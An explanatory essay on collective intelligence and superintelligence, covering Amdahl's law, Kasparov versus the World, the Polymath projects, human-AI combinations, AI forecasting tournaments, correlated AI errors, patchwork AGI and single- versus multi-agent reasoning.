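If part of a task can't be shared, there is a limit to how much faster extra people can finish it. Suppose one person needs one unit of time for the whole task, and a fraction q of it has to be done in sequence. If n people share the rest equally, they finish in q + (1 − q)/n units. They are therefore faster than one person by a factor of

1/(q + (1 − q)/n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. It gives these gains in speed:

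| Workers | Half in sequence | A tenth in sequence | A hundredth in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

When a tenth of the task is sequential, a million workers are barely faster than a thousand, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast as one. The real gain is often smaller, because this calculation leaves out the time people spend explaining their work to each other.

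The best-known achievements of networks of people and computers required little work to be done in sequence. Volunteers can write a million encyclopedia articles almost independently, and searchers in Texas and Oregon can look for balloons at the same time. A mathematical proof is harder to divide this way, because the second step may make no sense until somebody has found the first.

More people can still speed up a sequence of steps if each step depends partly on luck. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas in sequence, and a mathematician working alone has a 1 percent chance each day of finding the next one. One mathematician would need 1,000 days on average. If 100 work independently and share each idea at the end of the day, somebody finds the next one on 63 percent of days, so the proof takes about 16 days on average. However many people join, it takes at least ten days, so the speedup is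 at most 100-fold. That would be an enormous gain for mathematics, but a small one for a network of billions of people.

The formula also assumes that one person could eventually do the whole task, so it leaves out the advantage of combining different skills. If only one mathematician in a thousand would ever think of the next idea in a proof, a larger group is more likely to include such a person, and could finish a proof that a smaller group never would, as well as work faster. The limit on parallel work is therefore a strong argument against expecting intelligence to grow in proportion to the number of users, but a weaker argument against collective superintelligence.

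### Kasparov against the World

Both sides of the argument cite the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and the World. Arbital uses it as an example of how little a crowd adds in a game like chess. *Kasparov versus the World* (Nielsen, 2007) treats it as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond the ability of any member. The details of the game support a position between the two.

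The World had 24 hours to vote on each move. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part in the game, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Many were weak players. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. Moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10 percent of the vote.

The World's strong play depended on more than voting. In an earlier game of this kind, the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten the crowd. This time Microsoft, the sponsor, set up a discussion forum and appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves. Most of the experts ignored the forum, but one of the four, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, read it closely. She combined its best ideas with advice from grandmasters and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the replies to them and the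 arguments for and against each. People could then stop exploring moves that somebody had already refuted.

On move 10, Krush proposed a new move that Kasparov called a great contribution to chess. From then until move 50, the World always played what she recommended, even when the other advisers disagreed. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, and the game turned decisively in his favour only after move 51. The World resigned after move 62.

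Kasparov later claimed that he had really been playing against Krush's management team. Krush disagreed and stressed how much other people had contributed to her recommendations. Nielsen's explanation is that she knew the most about everyone's ideas, which seems more likely than her suddenly becoming Kasparov's equal. The World team probably played better than its best member, which counts against the claim that a group can play only about as well as its strongest player. Kasparov's victory doesn't show otherwise, because he was stronger than any of the World's advisers.

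Still, this was one game, and the World was at a disadvantage because Kasparov could read much of its discussion. The World also took a day for each move and needed one person to turn thousands of opinions into a plan. Even if it played better than any of its members, it lost to one person, so it was far from a superintelligence at chess.

### The Polymath projects

Mathematics is a better test of depth, because a group can try to solve a problem that no individual has solved. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to look for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The existing proof used advanced methods. Gowers asked people to post small, unfinished ideas as comments instead of working alone until they had something complete.

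Within about six weeks, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. A few dozen people had contributed, and they published the proof under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. As with Wikipedia, each person built on what others had written. But the group was more expert than an average crowd, since it included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal.

A later project began after Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. His bound depended on several quantities that different people could improve separately, and the Polymath group reduced the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then found a new method that reduced it to 600. The group adopted his method and lowered the bound to 246.

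Another Polymath project tried to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s must become very unbalanced somewhere along evenly spaced positions. The group made progress but got stuck. Tao solved it alone in 2015, using a simplification from the project and recent work by other mathematicians.

These cases fit the distinction between breadth and depth fairly well. The group was extremely good at improving existing methods, while individuals came up with the decisive new methods in the two later projects. But those individuals also relied on the group, and the first project found its proof through open discussion. A network can evidently make expert mathematicians faster and more productive. None of the projects produced mathematics that was beyond the best individuals in the way that calculus is beyond a chimpanzee.

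### How the answer depends on the baseline

No present network is a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires performance far better than that of any current cognitive system, including the best human collectives. He ties the standard to the early twenty-first century, so a future network could meet it by greatly surpassing the institutions of that period. Similarly, he says present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands without writing.

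A member of the reading group found it odd to hold organisations to a higher standard. If something special happens when a machine becomes much more intelligent than a person, we might expect it to happen when an organisation does too. One possible answer is that the higher standard picks out changes that are still to come, whereas companies and scientific journals have already changed the world, so we don't need to forecast their effects. That would explain why we are interested in a threshold, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that intelligence itself works differently above it.

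If we instead compare the network with one very capable person, as Weyl in effect does, Google and Wikipedia are far better at storing and finding knowledge, and social media are far better at reaching many people quickly. These abilities apply to almost every subject, but they are only a few kinds of mental work. The network is not clearly better than a good general at strategy, or than a good novelist at writing a long, coherent book. It therefore doesn't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which required superiority in practically every field.

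The more broadly the network is defined, the more general its intelligence appears. If it includes every laboratory, company and government that uses the Internet, it can design aircraft and discover medicines. But "the network" then means modern civilisation, and most of its intelligence comes from trained specialists and the institutions that employ them, many of which are older than the web.

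## What happens when AI systems take over parts of the network

AI systems now do some of the work that people used to do in these networks, such as drafting Community Notes and answering programmers' questions. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, expect AI to strengthen human groups, because people and machines are good at different things. But an AI system may instead replace the people it was meant to help. It may also make people's contributions more alike, which leaves the network with fewer distinct contributions to combine.

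### People and AI on the same task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

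The average conceals opposite results. In one set of experiments, the AI had the same accuracy on two tasks, and the researchers drew participants from the same pool:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, people saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Across all the experiments, when people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore it.

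The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose among fixed options, and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because it was based on only 34 results.

Most of the AI in those experiments was an older kind that classifies or predicts. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The margins of error for the 2024 and 2026 losses overlap, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown, but better AI evidently hasn't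 removed it.

Dividing work between people and AI looks more promising than it did in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In the newer studies, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as something to test in further experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

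Beating the better of the two partners is also a demanding standard. It assumes that somebody knows beforehand which partner is better, and picking the winner afterwards slightly favours whichever was lucky. But the claim that a network of people and AI is on the way to superintelligence depends on the network meeting this standard, because if the AI would do better without the people, the network isn't the source of the improvement.

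### AI forecasters against crowds

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison between a crowd and a machine, because both can answer the same questions and be scored against what happens. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said in February that people were still ahead of AI models. It projected that the models would overtake the combined forecast of its users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

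Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots, programs that research a question and submit a forecast. From January to April 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions as the bots, which could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' answers into one team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on other questions. In the table, a score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The earlier results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses.

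| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals had a narrow lead in 2026, but 99 questions are too few to tell whether they were really better. They won 64 percent of the questions, though the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

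On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

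The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournament with professionals. The people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters, and Metaculus (2026) calls the Cup a way for developers to test their bots against human participants. Forecasters earn more points the longer they stay close to the truth, which suits a program that can check the news all day. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. Beating individual people is also easier than beating their combined forecast.

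ForecastBench, a separate benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute published a report titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus tournament avoids this problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same months.

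A market price may be the hardest crowd forecast to beat, since it combines the bets of many traders. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that came with a current market price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters. Copying the price would have outscored most of the AIs on these questions. The correction is strict, though, so a forecaster with a small real advantage could have failed the test.

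Some AI forecasters have made money by betting against market prices. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, earned 6 percent on $100,000 in about three months, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These results suggest that some prices are wrong, but the developer's return is one of the best in the exchange's history, and traders who lose their money rarely get written about.

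### Combining or replacing the forecasters

People and AI might forecast better together. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment also argues for using superforecasters together with AI. But the study measured how much AI helps people, and most AI also helped people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. A better test would combine the forecasts of the ten professionals and the ten bots on the same questions and check whether the combination beat both teams.

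AI may take over forecasting because it is cheaper, even before it is as accurate as the best human forecasters. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Many customers will accept a slightly worse forecast at that price, and for most questions nobody would have hired superforecasters anyway.

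AI forecasters replace the crowd's judgment more than its knowledge. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. People still had to count the votes and write the newsletters. AI forecasters can search far more of the public record than a human forecaster can, but like chatbots that answer programming questions, they depend on people to keep producing it.

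AI forecasters' record also comes mostly from ordinary forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top people at these, but that it did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for instance, how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Crowds might keep their advantage longer on such questions, which governments and companies need answered when they choose between policies.

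### When the contributors share a model

An AI that is more accurate than any single person can still be a poor replacement for a crowd. Suppose that one person's typical error is 10 and one AI's is only 6, but the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for people. The correlation formula for averages then gives:

| Forecaster | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One person | 10 |
| One AI | 6 |
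| Average of 100 people | 3.3 |
| Average of 100 AIs | 5.4 |
| Both averages, equally weighted | 3.2 |
| Both averages, with three quarters of the weight on people | 2.8 |

The average forecast of a hundred AIs is barely more accurate than one AI's forecast, and less accurate than the average of a hundred people who are individually much less accurate. The last two rows assume that people's errors are unrelated to the AIs'. In that case, adding the AIs improves the crowd's forecast even though their average is worse than the people's, but only if the people keep forecasting too.

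These figures are invented, and nobody has a general figure for how closely AI systems' errors correlate. Still, people who build forecasting bots act as if the correlation is high. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends combining models from different companies, and one successful developer added xAI's Grok because its errors differed from the other models' errors. In two small trials, asking a single model to play several personalities brought little or no improvement, as we would expect if the personalities shared the model's mistakes.

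The 2026 tournament roughly shows how quickly pooling bots stops helping. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the team of professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, with no clear difference by size, and larger teams did worse. This pattern is consistent with highly correlated errors, but the bots added to the larger teams were also weaker forecasters, so correlation may not be the main reason for the decline.

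In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents built on OpenAI's models searched for studies, read them and extracted the results. An agent built on an Anthropic model then checked samples of 30 papers, and agreed with 90 percent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 percent of those made from full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models from different families may still make similar errors, so the agreement doesn't prove that the decisions were right.

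Similar contributions also hurt a network that selects or builds. A group looking for a good idea benefits from a wide range of proposals, because it can discard the bad ones and needs only one outstanding idea. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the diversity of what they produced collectively. Each writer has a good reason to use the AI, even if the group ends up with fewer distinct ideas.

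The same could happen to prediction markets. Veniamin Veselovsky, one of Preseen's founders, predicts in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasting systems will soon dominate public prediction markets. He sells such systems, so he may be too confident. But if he is right and most traders rely on the same three or four models, market prices could reflect those models' errors while appearing to combine the independent judgments of thousands of people.

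### General intelligence from many agents

AI systems could also form a network of their own. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. They propose that AGI may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own, and call this a patchwork AGI.

For example, a group of AI agents could produce a financial report together. One agent would receive the request and divide up the work. A second would search for company filings, a third would extract the figures, a fourth would write code to analyse them, and the first would assemble the report. If enough agents with different skills could find and hire each other, the group might eventually be able to do everything that people do.

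The main reason to expect this is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and developers have an incentive to build many specialised agents. Common communication standards make these agents easier to combine. A better program for assigning tasks could then suddenly increase the group's abilities, even if no individual agent improved.

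The proposal resembles the global brain, with agents in place of people, but it avoids one objection to the older idea. Google, Wikipedia and social media have no general way to take a new problem, split it up and send each part to someone who can solve it. Agents can do this for one another and exchange information much faster than people can talk. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might even form without a central coordinator, if agents could find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lacked.

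Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI as a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields. This is a good test because it compares the group with its best member. A network can also meet it when people do some of the work. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks, the network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

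In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy the accounts helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court, for example, depends more on the roles of judge and jury than on who fills them.

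Part of their evidence comes from earlier experiments on single models. Evans and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step often produce something like a debate, in which several points of view question and correct one another. Encouraging this made the models more accurate on hard problems. This is evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but it weakens the case for networks, because a model that can hold the debate by itself may not need other agents.

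The historical argument has a similar problem. Our ancestors had to cooperate to become more capable because they could not enlarge their brains, whereas engineers can enlarge a model or train it for longer. When Tomašev and colleagues were writing, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported at least 16 hours for one model, at a 50 percent success rate. If single models keep improving this fast, one of them may become general before any patchwork does, although there would still be economic reasons to use cheaper specialists.

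According to Tomašev and colleagues, another advantage is that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a designer has to trade easy coordination against the variety that lets agents catch each other's errors.

### Many agents or one at the same cost

A group of agents can beat a single agent simply by using more computing power. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) removes this advantage by giving both the same budget of tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces as it reasons. On questions that require several facts in sequence, single agents consistently matched or beat the groups.

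Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If one agent reads a document X and sends a summary Y to another agent, whose answer Z depends only on the summary, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. The second agent's answer can't contain more information about the document than the summary did. A single agent that keeps the whole document in view doesn't lose anything this way, though it may overlook something in a long text that a good summary would have made obvious.

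*PACE* (2026) breaks the results down by token budget. With only 100 tokens, groups of agents that debated one another led by 0.077 in average score, but that limit cut both sides' reasoning short. Single agents led slightly at larger budgets, by 0.012 at 500 tokens and by 0.023 to 0.035 from 1,000 to 10,000. *PACE* also describes a study by Kim and others on coding tasks, in which groups stopped being useful once a single agent was already capable, because agents spent effort on coordination and passed on errors.

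But some strong results favor groups of agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that a group's relative advantage grows with the number of steps in a task. It also cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a separate agent, while no single agent came close to completing it. The proof and Tran and Kiela's experiments rest on different assumptions about what each agent knows and how much overhead communication adds, so they don't contradict each other.

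Groups can be much more reliable than single agents on very long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in a thousand has practically no chance of finishing a million steps without one. If five such agents attempt every step and the majority decides, the group makes a mistake only when at least three fail on the same step. When their failures are independent, that happens about once in 100 million steps, so the group finishes the task correctly about 99 percent of the time.

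The result depends heavily on the agents failing independently. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives an example in which each attempt fails with probability ε and a share ρ of that risk is common to all attempts. However many agents vote, the chance of a mistake can't fall below ρε. If 1 percent of the risk is shared in the million-step task, the group can expect about ten mistakes, and its chance of a perfect result falls from 99 percent to about 1 in 22,000. To get below that limit, the designer would need agents that fail for different reasons, or a way to check each step that doesn't rely on the agents' opinions.
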